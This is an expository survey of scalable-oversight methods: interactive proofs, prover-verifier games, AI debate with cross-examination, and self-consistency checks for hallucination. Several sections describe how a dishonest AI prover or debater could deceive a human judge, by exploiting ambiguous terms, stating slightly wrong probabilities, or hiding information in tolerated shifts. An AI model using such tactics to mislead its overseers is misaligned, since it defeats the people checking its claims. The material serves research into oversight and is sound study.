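For a formula with *n* variables, a polynomial in which no variable has a power above *d*, and a prime modulus *p*, a false claim that no satisfying assignment exists goes undetected with probability at most *nd*/*p*. With 30 variables, powers up to 10 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in a quadrillion. If only one of the roughly one billion assignments satisfied the formula, a verifier that tried one at random would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

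A verifier that could count a formula's satisfying assignments itself would not need a prover. But an algorithm that counted them in polynomial time for every formula could also be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and according to Eurasia Review, nobody knows whether that is possible.

### What one prover can prove

Adi Shamir extended the sum-check idea from counting to a far larger class of problems, proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every true "yes" has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

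Deciding who wins the naming-and-challenging game is in PSPACE when every variable is true or false, however many times the sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". A judge who watches one play of the game learns little unless the challenger is good. Because IP = PSPACE, a judge who can toss coins can instead question the prover alone and become almost certain that the prover has a winning strategy. Shamir's proof turns "for every x" into a product of the values at 0 and 1, much as sum-check turns a count into a sum. These products quickly raise the powers in the polynomial, so the proof needs extra steps to keep them low.

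For problems in this class, the equation also removes the asymmetry between existence and non-existence claims. A computer that can answer a yes-or-no question within its memory can also answer the opposite question by swapping "yes" and "no". So if "there is an assignment that satisfies this formula" has an interactive proof, "no assignment satisfies this formula" has one too.

A polynomial-time verifier also cannot go beyond PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however it questions a single prover. This is because a computer with that much memory and unlimited time could go through every possible exchange between the verifier and the prover and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

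The honest prover in Shamir's protocol may need far more computing power than any real machine has. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later found *doubly efficient* proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. These work best for computations that a machine can do in a few consecutive layers, with many operations in parallel in each. Soundness still holds against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

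### The missing polynomial

In the last check of sum-check, the verifier could multiply 37 by 64 because it had the formula. An engineer who wants to test the claim "none of the 1,000 documents reports a failure of part P" has no such formula.

She could try to make one by giving each document a number written as ten binary digits and defining *f* to be 1 if the document with those digits reports a failure and 0 if it does not. A polynomial in ten variables agrees with *f* on every document, so she and the prover could start the protocol. At the end she would need the polynomial's value at a random point such as (37, 64, 12, ...). No document corresponds to that point, so she could not find the value by opening a single document. The value is a weighted sum of the values of *f* for all 1,000 documents, and she could work it out only by reading the whole archive.

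Human judgment raises the same difficulty, since nobody can write "this clause is fair to both parties" as a polynomial. In the mathematical models, an oracle supplies such judgments. A proof technique *relativizes* if it still works when the computation can consult any oracle, and the proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which says an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

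A cleverer protocol cannot avoid this in general. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient proof system of this kind covers every computation with an oracle. As Chen and colleagues explain the intuition, the result of a computation may depend on every one of the oracle's answers being right, so if the answers follow no pattern, the verifier would have to check them all. The claim "None does" depends on the oracle's answers in this way, because a single "yes" among 1,000 makes it false.

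Chen and colleagues found two situations in which questioning a single prover still works. In the first, the computation is *robust*: its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one version of their protocol, the prover writes out every question to the oracle with its answer and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. The fingerprint fixes every line, so the prover cannot change one later. The prover then shows, by a cryptographic protocol, that the list leads to the claimed result. Finally the verifier picks 2/ε lines at random and puts those questions to the oracle itself. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, all of the checks miss them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repetition makes this smaller. With ε at 5%, the verifier checks 40 lines, however long the list is. (This version is safe only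 against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could forge the fingerprint.)

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle stands for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with one person's error doesn't mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority view of several people.

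This does not help with "none does". Changing a single answer out of 1,000 reverses the result, so ε would have to be below 1/1,000 and the engineer would have to make more than 2,000 checks on an archive of 1,000 documents. Having five people read each document would protect her against misreadings, but the one failure report would be just as rare, since it would account for five answers out of 5,000 instead of one out of 1,000.

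In the second situation, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs to consult it only once, at a random point. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be converted into this form. The verifier then needs trustworthy values at points that correspond to no entry in the database, so someone she trusts must already have processed all of it. This could be realistic for a public database with a reliable keeper, but it doesn't help with an archive that only the prover has read.

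Both protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people cannot describe how to perform the task.

### A verifier who makes mistakes

The verifiers discussed so far make no mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) relaxed the definitions to suit language models and people. They trained small models to grade solutions to school mathematics problems. A grader should accept most correct solutions and few of the wrong ones that a "sneaky" prover from the same family of models can find with limited optimization. This measures the grader's error rate against particular provers but doesn't guarantee a low rate against all provers, as soundness would.

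Zhang and colleagues keep the guarantee but replace the verifier with a fallible person. In their conference schedule example, the organizer first lists all *J* requirements, then in each round draws one at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares these with the original records. If the schedule has a fault, each round exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the system says. The check would miss a fault that breaks no listed requirement, so the list has to be complete.

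The organizer also keeps a running score, which starts at 1. If a check fails, the organizer rejects the claim and ends the review. If it passes, they multiply the score by 1/*q̄*, where *q̄* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check, allowing for mistakes by the person doing it. If a check done correctly passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the person does it correctly with probability at least *c*, then *q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. If they run out of time first, they reject it, but only because they did not gather enough evidence.

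The first theorem is that the organizer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. When the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it does not rise. A gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, with δ at 5%, the score for a false claim reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

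The second theorem concerns true claims. Let *a* be a lower limit on the chance that an honest system gives an adequate answer in a given round. If the organizer needs *K* rounds, and *a* and *c* are the same in every round, they accept a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)ᴷ. This lower limit falls with each added round, because the system may cite the wrong record or the organizer may misread the right one. Adding rounds to catch more false claims therefore also makes the organizer more likely to reject a true one.

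Zhang and colleagues count 100 requirements for a schedule of ten sessions. With *c* at 90% and δ at 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. Only random draws have a known chance of finding a fault. If the organizer draws a requirement at random in one round out of five and spends the other four following up whatever looks suspicious in the conversation, the number rises to 1,663.

If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability 0.9, the second theorem guarantees an AI system that always answers adequately only a 0.9³³² chance of being accepted over 332 rounds, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The true chance may be much higher, since the theorem allows for every mistake by the organizer leading to a rejection. For the guarantee to reach 80%, the organizer would have to carry out about 99.93% of the checks correctly.

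Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a check that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose an AI system claims that a table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, so that none of the 400 entries in C is wrong. Recomputing one entry at random would catch a lone error with probability 1/400. Freivalds's method is to draw a column *t* of twenty random 0s and 1s and compare A times (B times *t*) with C times *t*. The digit in *t* that multiplies the wrong entry can be 0 or 1. Whatever the other digits are, at least one of those values makes the two results differ in that entry's row, so one check catches the error with probability at least 1/2.

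Because each check is so much stronger, a short review can be enough. Zhang and colleagues allow at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim and a 10% chance of rejecting a true one, and assume figures for how reliably a person works at a given level of effort. With four checks, the bound on false acceptance is 6.5%, which is above the limit. Five checks lower it to 3.3% and still guarantee a true claim a 91% chance of passing. With six, that guarantee falls below 90%, so only a review of exactly five checks meets both limits. Multiplying the tables out in one go, with the same total effort, gives a 6.2% bound on false acceptance, which exceeds the 5% limit.

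The comparison depends on how tiring a person finds the long multiplication. If it is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, doing it in one go also meets both limits. They chose these figures for illustration, and their simulations cannot supply the real ones because a language model played the verifier. Measuring the real figures would be difficult, because the theorems require a limit on human error that holds in every round against every possible prover. A person's average accuracy would not be enough, since a prover could give accurate answers in a form that is easy to misread.

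### One fault in a hundred

Human error accounts for only a small part of the 332 checks. Suppose the organizer never makes a mistake and exactly one of the 100 requirements fails. Each random draw misses it with probability 0.99, so it takes 299 draws to find it with at least 95% probability.

Most of that effort goes into redrawing requirements already checked. If one of the 100 requirements fails, an organizer who crosses each one off after checking it needs 95 draws, the same share as the engineer's 950 documents out of 1,000. Stopping there saves only five checks, and doing those five would settle the question for certain. If ten requirements fail, 25 draws are enough.

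## Debate and cross-examination between two systems

Working alone, the organizer who checked the conference schedule could need 95 random draws to find one fault. In a debate, a second AI system that knows which requirement the schedule breaks can name it, so the organizer only has to check that one.

### The rules of the 2018 game

Irving and colleagues describe a game for two debaters and a human judge:

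1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the answers and statements and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum.

The judge's instruction might be to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. The game is mainly a way to train the systems. Once they play it well, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate.

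In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice's answer amounts to a non-existence claim, that no destination is better than Alaska, and Bali is Bob's counterexample. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose because she would have abandoned her original claim. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

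A complete case for Alaska would cover every point and counterpoint about every destination, but the debate follows only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

The approach assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plausible when one system claims that something doesn't exist and the challenger has found a counterexample. For other kinds of claim, Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test. It can also stop being true during training. Two debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to refute, forget how to refute them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while.

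### From one move to many

To work out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. What the judge can settle then depends on how many moves come before the verdict:

| Moves before the verdict | Form of the claim | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works out the answer alone | P |
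| One | There is an *x* that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts *x* and *y* | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of the question | There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* such that ... | PSPACE |

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A judge who hears from one system can also check a witness that the system supplies, and so can decide problems in NP. Each further move adds a "there is" or a "for every", as in the game of naming and challenging. After the last move, every variable has a value, and the judge only has to answer the leaf question of whether that combination passes.

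Debate can solve every problem in PSPACE because each one can be rewritten as a game of this form with a polynomial number of moves. It cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that questioning a single prover cannot.

The extra moves help to test claims about exact numbers. Suppose the prover says that exactly 37 of the 1,000 documents report a failure, when the true number is 38. No single document can show that the total is wrong. Irving and colleagues give a procedure for such claims, using the example of counting prime numbers. In the archive, the prover would have to split its total, saying for example that 20 of the reports are in the first 500 documents and 17 in the last 500. Since 37 is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong too, and the challenger says which. If it picks the first 500, the prover splits the 20 between documents 1 to 250 and 251 to 500,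 and so on. After ten splits, the two sides disagree about a single document. The engineer only has to check that each of the ten pairs adds up to the number it was split from, and then open that document.

Unlike Shamir's method for a single prover, the ten splits do not need the claim to be written as a polynomial. They work just as well when a person has to read a document to find out what it reports, so debate can be used with human judgment.

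### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not falsify a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge.

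The table gives the share of images on which the judge reached the right verdict:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Part of the gain in the last column comes from an easier choice, because with commitment the judge compared only two digits instead of picking from ten, as it did without debate. On the other hand, the experiment counted the liar as winning if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge. In the middle column the judge still chose among all ten, and debate helped by 11.5 and 15 percentage points.

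Requiring the liar to commit to a digit in advance made a large difference, because otherwise it could wait to see which pixels the honest debater revealed and then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit fitted them.

The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink in them. A liar could therefore show the judge pixels that supported the false claim, but an honest debater could not show the best evidence against it, such as a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

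### How much of a debate the judge has to read

A long debate is of little use to a judge who has to read all of it, so in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge needs to read. Both debaters know the whole *n*-bit input. The judge can look up single bits of the input or the debate transcript, choosing each one based on the bits already seen. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the smallest number of lookups with which the honest side can always win.

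We can represent each of the archive's 1,000 documents as one bit, which is 1 if the document reports a failure of part P. The question is whether any bit is 1.

The lower bound comes from counting the places the judge might look. Each lookup has two possible results, and each result can send the judge somewhere different. With nine lookups, a judge's rule can cover at most 511 different places over all possible debates. The answer can depend on any of the 1,000 documents, and the judge could never open some of them, so the judge needs at least ten lookups. In general, the number is at least log₂ *n* for any question whose answer can depend on every bit.

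One upper bound on the number of lookups the judge needs comes from drawing the question as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates and playing the game of naming and challenging on it. The debater defending the value 1 picks an input at each "or" gate, and the other debater picks one at each "and" gate, until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge uses one lookup for each level of the circuit, plus one. "Does any document report a failure?" takes ten levels of "or" gates, so 11 lookups are enough. The judge uses ten to read the document's number and the eleventh to check the document.

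Cross-examination, in the sense of pointing to one wrong step, is a better method for circuits with many levels. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other gives the number of a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs. This takes log₂ *s* + 3 lookups for a circuit with *s* gates. With a million gates in 1,000 levels, the judge makes about 23 lookups instead of 1,001.

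The main theorem applies this method to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, one debater writes out the whole calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the other points to a wrong step. The questions that can be settled this way with a number of lookups proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each input length. An efficient debate can therefore settle any question within its reach while the judge reads very little. Letting the judge look up bits at random hardly helps, because a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 lookups.

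For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is about 20 lookups, and the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the upper bound is 43, which is still tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 lookups are enough however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general figure. Closing the gap between the bounds would be hard, because proving that some problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 lookups would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates. The best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*.

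The measure counts each bit looked up equally, however much effort it takes, so opening document 412 and deciding whether it reports a failure is one lookup, the same as reading one binary digit of the number 412. It also leaves out the debaters' work, although one of them may have to write out a trillion gate values and the other has to find the wrong one. The results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so few lookups.

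### A word with two meanings

Pointing to one wrong step works only if everyone agrees on what the step means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this went wrong in debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, and the goal was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read each debate.

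In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or answer with new ones. The researchers responded with stricter rules, under which each round focused on a single disputed sub-claim. Those rules exposed a problem with ambiguity, because debaters had 250 characters for an argument and a short claim taken out of context can often mean several things.

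In one example, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Part of its argument is that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, that is true, but the debater counts 5 twice, because it has already included 5 among the primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the sub-claim is false, because only 7 is left. The argument fails on either reading, but the debater can defend each part by choosing the reading that suits it.

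The same thing can happen in the archive. Suppose that part P is a seal, and that document 412 describes it as "worn beyond tolerance" but not broken. No document describes it as broken. The prover argues:

- Claim 1: No document reports a failure of part P.
- Claim 2: If no document reports a failure, part P was within tolerance at every recorded inspection.
- Conclusion: Part P was within tolerance at every recorded inspection.

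The conclusion is false, and whichever meaning "failure" has, one of the claims is false too:

| Meaning of "failure" | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The seal broke | True | False, because a worn seal can be out of tolerance without breaking |
| The seal broke or wore beyond tolerance | False, because of document 412 | True |

If the challenger attacks claim 1 and cites document 412, the prover replies that a worn seal has not failed, since failure means breaking. The engineer opens the document, sees no break and rules for the prover. If the challenger attacks claim 2 instead, the prover replies that a seal out of tolerance has obviously failed, so an archive without failures contains only seals within tolerance. The engineer finds this reasonable and again rules for the prover. Each debate follows only one line of argument, so she never sees the two replies together.

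If an argument contains only one ambiguous word, the challenger could ask what it means before deciding what to attack, or explain to the engineer that the prover's argument depends on both meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, even for a fairly simple phrase like "the displacement of the iceberg". When an argument contains more ambiguous terms than the judge has time to sort out, the dishonest side can always exploit the ones left unresolved.

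### Questioning a copy

As a remedy, Barnes and colleagues propose letting the challenger question a copy of the prover as it was when it wrote the disputed words. This is easy to do with a language model by running it again without the later messages. The copy has no information about which claim the challenger will attack, so it cannot choose a meaning to avoid the attack.

In the archive, the challenger waits until the prover has written its argument, then asks a copy of the prover whether a seal that is worn beyond tolerance but unbroken counts as a failure. If the copy says yes, the challenger attacks claim 1 and names document 412. If the copy says no, the challenger attacks claim 2, citing the same document as an example of a seal that was out of tolerance but had not "failed". If the prover then switches to the other meaning of "failed", the challenger shows the engineer the copy's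 answer.

The prover could try to avoid this by having its copies answer at random. But the challenger may put the same question to about ten copies and choose which answer to show. If each copy says yes or no with equal probability, the chance that none of the ten contradicts what the prover says later is 1 in 1,024. The questioning takes place outside the debate, so it takes none of the engineer's time unless the challenger quotes from it.

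This gives the judge the kind of commitment that helped so much in the digit experiment, without making the prover define every word in advance. But it commits the prover only to what the prover meant. If the engineer counts worn seals as failures and the prover consistently does not, the prover can answer every question without contradicting its statement that no document reports a failure, and that statement can still mislead her.

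### What the copies add in theory

In the mathematical model, cross-examination extends the class of questions that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a witness that can be checked in exponential time and may itself be exponentially long. Such a witness could have more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Ordinary debate fails here for the same reason as in the archive. A dishonest debater's description of the middle of a huge calculation has to be short enough for the judge to read, so it fits a vast number of exact states. Some of these states follow from the beginning of the calculation and others lead to the claimed end, but none do both. The challenger cannot say which half is wrong, because the debater has not committed to any one state.

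Copies can answer questions about details of a calculation too long for anyone to write out, such as the value of one bit at one step. Since they cannot communicate and don't know how the debate has gone, they can agree only by answering from a plan made beforehand. The plan works like an exponentially long document from which the judge reads a few entries. If it describes a false calculation, it contains a wrong step, and the challenger can lead the debate to that step. If the copies have no consistent plan, the challenger can get two of them to contradict each other.

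For this to work, the challenger has to predict correctly how the copies will answer before it chooses where to attack. Barnes and colleagues rely on the two debaters being copies of the same model, so that any information available to one is available to the other. But two copies with opposite assignments may work on different parts of the problem, and then neither has access to the other's plan.

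### Objections to cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues themselves suspect that the game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates have no secret way to agree on a move, so any reasoning that leads a player to expect "rock" from a teammate is also available to the other team, which can play "paper". A dishonest debater has a similar problem, because its copies need to agree with each other while surprising an opponent that reasons exactly as they do. The lack of an equilibrium would be a serious problem for the theory, because the case for debate depends on what the systems do in equilibrium. Barnes and colleagues also warn that training might become unstable.

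Another concern is that judges are told to assume one debater is completely honest, so a single proven lie settles the debate. This makes judging easier, and it does no harm if honesty beats every dishonest strategy. But early in training, both systems may be partly dishonest. If judges reliably reward only perfect honesty, a system gains little by becoming somewhat more honest, and may never learn to be fully honest.

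People cannot be copied, so the researchers suggested an untested version for human debaters in teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a word, the debater's partner reads the debate only up to the point where the word appeared and answers the same question as the debater. The challenger's partner then sees both answers, and the challenger's team wins the debate if that partner correctly guesses which answer came from the debater's partner.

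Readers found several weaknesses in this version in the discussion below the write-up. A blind guess is right half the time, so any debater whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should demand the test, whether or not the opponent has done anything wrong. One reader proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with the challenger winning if the two partners' answers differ, but saw that an obscure and irrelevant question could lead two honest partners to give different answers. Another pointed out that partners could agree to answer "yes" to everything, and someone replied that the challenger can word its question so that "yes" helps its own case. These objections apply mostly to the version for people, because with language models the challenger can question many copies and no one has to guess who was in the room.

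The write-up also did not settle how to handle false arguments so long that neither debater can find the error. Later research studied this problem.

### Debate when people's judgments vary

All the results so far assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each leaf question has one definite answer. Neither is realistic. If 100 engineers read document 412, perhaps 75 would call the worn seal a failure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops both assumptions.

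If the honest debater has unlimited computing power, debate rules can look sound even though honesty wins only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system could do. In *doubly-efficient* debate, the honest debater needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited power. The number of human judgments the judge asks for does not grow with the length of the work. These requirements turn the slogan that lying is harder than refuting a lie into a condition that protocols can be tested against.

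If human judgments are definite, pointing to one wrong step meets the condition, because the challenger can find that step by doing the same work as the prover. Uncertain judgments are harder to handle, because a dishonest prover can report a series of plausible outcomes that almost never occur together, such as a coin coming up heads 40 times in a row. The challenger then has no single wrong step to point to. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 but left it open.

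The 2023 protocol solves it by taking the outcome of each step out of the prover's hands. The two sides start with an agreed plan of *T* steps, some of which call for a human judgment. The prover claims that the plan ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. They then go through the plan in order:

1. The prover states the probability that this step comes out "yes", given the earlier results it depends on. For document 412 it might say 0.75.
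2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using copies so that neither number depends on the other. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no larger than the stated probability, the step counts as "yes", and otherwise as "no". Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so document 412 counts as a failure report.
4. The challenger may stop the debate at this point by disputing the stated probability. If it doesn't, they move on to the next step.
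5. If the challenger stops the debate, the judge collects many human judgments on the disputed step alone. The challenger wins if the share of "yes" answers is too far from the stated probability, and the prover wins if it is close enough.
6. If the challenger never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The sum in step 2 is random as long as one side picks its number at random, so a dishonest prover cannot arrange 40 heads in a row. It can cheat only by stating wrong probabilities, which the challenger can dispute.

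Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out a study and gives a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger objects, human raters look at only that study, and the prover wins if about three quarters of them find one. The raters therefore settle how often people would judge the study to be clearly flawed, but those judgments may be wrong.

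### The size of the constants

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long plan. The theorem limits this with a number *K*. If every human judgment in the plan becomes more or less likely by at most some small amount, the probability of the final "yes" must change by less than *K* times that amount. A plan that depends on a single judgment has a *K* of about 1. The protocol's other parameters follow from *K*:

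| Quantity | Formula | Value for *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision parameter *d* | 150*K* | 150 |
| Difference at which the prover loses a disputed step | 1/(4*d*) | 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points |
| Samples the judge takes of the disputed step | 192*d*² ln 100 | 19.9 million |
| Samples an honest debater takes of each step, for *T* = 1,000 | 192*d*² ln(100*T*) | 49.7 million |

The third line is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605. If the disputed step is a human judgment, people have to make that judgment 19.9 million times. At one minute each, this would take one person about 166 years of full-time work. The debaters' own samples don't require human judgments, because the debaters predict what people would say. Under the theorem, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. To be right 95% of the time, the judge would need a majority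 verdict from about 65 such debates.

The number is so large partly because the judge has to tell a true probability of 75% from one of 75.17%, and partly because the proof uses a loose estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such estimates, would give the same precision with about 3.3 million samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean with different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. The theorem is meant to show that for a fixed *K*, the number of human judgments stays the same whether the plan has a thousand steps or a billion, not to set how many judgments to collect in practice.

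The protocol is poorly suited to non-existence claims even on those terms, because *K* is large for them. Suppose the plan is to ask one person about each of the 1,000 documents and to answer "none" if every reply is no. If all the documents are clean but each reply has a 0.1% chance of being a mistaken "yes", the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. For very small error rates, the effect on the result is almost 1,000 times the error in each judgment, so *K* has to be 1,000. The number of samples grows with the square of *K* and reaches about 20 trillion. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is about 32 for a thousand steps, so the engineer would do far better to read the archive.

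She can lower *K* to about 15 by having five people read each document and going with the majority, because isolated mistakes then mostly cancel out. She would still need 4.5 billion samples.

The tolerance in the second line of the table also lets the prover make small shifts without losing a dispute. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a prover can use such shifts to pass on information unrelated to the question.

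### Debating a witness

In a version of the protocol for existence claims, the prover first names a witness, and the two sides then debate the steps of checking it. If the witness is false, an honest challenger can expose it with a modest amount of computing, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. If the existence claim is true, the honest prover is also efficient, but the theorem assumes that the prover has been given the witness and doesn't count the time needed to find it.

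Slides by Brown-Cohen and colleagues include an invented debate of this kind. One AI system says that it could reverse the "one-way" function on which Bitcoin relies, in effect claiming that a fast algorithm for doing so exists. Its opponent replies that the first system couldn't even describe the algorithm. After some technical-sounding talk that the judge can't assess, the opponent produces a list of inputs and predicts that any program the first system offers will take more than an hour or fail on at least one of them. The first system hands over its code, the judge runs it, and it doesn't work.

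The judge can reject the claim without understanding any of the earlier argument. But the test covered only one program, so a faster algorithm that neither system has found might still exist, and a debate about a witness gives the judge no way to rule that out.

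## Questioning one model for contradictions and invented sources

In the debate about Bitcoin's one-way function, the judge could run the program that one side provided. A user of an AI system often has no program to run and no second system to argue with the first, but she can keep asking questions. If two answers contradict each other, she can tell without consulting any outside source that at least one is false.

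### An examiner without a reference text

Cohen and colleagues use an examiner model to look for contradictions in an examinee model's answers about a claim. The examiner can generate follow-up questions for up to five turns before it labels the claim "correct" or "incorrect". If it gives neither label, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations, the claim counts as rejected.

The same model can play both examiner and examinee with different instructions. In one example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus and described Hera as a goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner rejected the claim.

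The researchers drew 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. In the main test, ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. The last column shows how many false claims they detected by only asking ChatGPT whether it was sure.

| Collection | Claims that were false | False claims caught (recall) | Rejections that were right (precision) | Caught by "Are you sure?" |
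|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 35.7% |

A user who believed only the claims that passed the examination would have cut the share of false claims among those she believed on PopQA from 54% to about 18%, but she would also have rejected about 15% of the true ones. Telling ChatGPT to answer "I don't know" when unsure caught 52% to 67% of the false claims, but only 49% to 70% of the claims it rejected were false.

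On Natural Questions, taking a majority vote over three examinations probably helped GPT-3 more than the follow-up questions, to which Cohen and colleagues give much of the credit. GPT-3's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.0 with both, 68.5 for a single examination with follow-ups, and 68.3 with neither.

The researchers also asked the models for deliberately false claims, such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica". ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of these by majority vote. They are probably easier to catch than unintended errors, because a model that can produce a false answer on request can often give the true one when questioned.

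A model that makes an honest mistake may make other mistakes that support it. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and when the examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the examinee again answered eight. The researchers read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee also gave a wrong answer to at least one question. The researchers suspect that the model had stored many false claims that agree with one another.

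The models in these tests, GPT-3, ChatGPT and the small LLaMA-7B, are long out of date. Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that they repeat the same mistake on every attempt at least as often as smaller models do. Repeating a question exposes only mistakes that change between attempts, so it catches a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

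Models still contradict themselves, though. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. Eight configurations of recent models answered wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. Many of the models that chose wrongly could answer correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. An examiner that happened to ask about the deciding fact could then have pointed out a contradiction.

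Other researchers have compared ways of finding such mistakes without looking anything up. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used method from 2023, asks a model the same thing several times and compares the answers. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) checks the individual facts in an answer. On a set of web questions, its method scored 0.66 on a combined measure of precision and recall, against 0.54 for a version of SelfCheckGPT. Increasing SelfCheckGPT's samples from five to twenty did not change its score.

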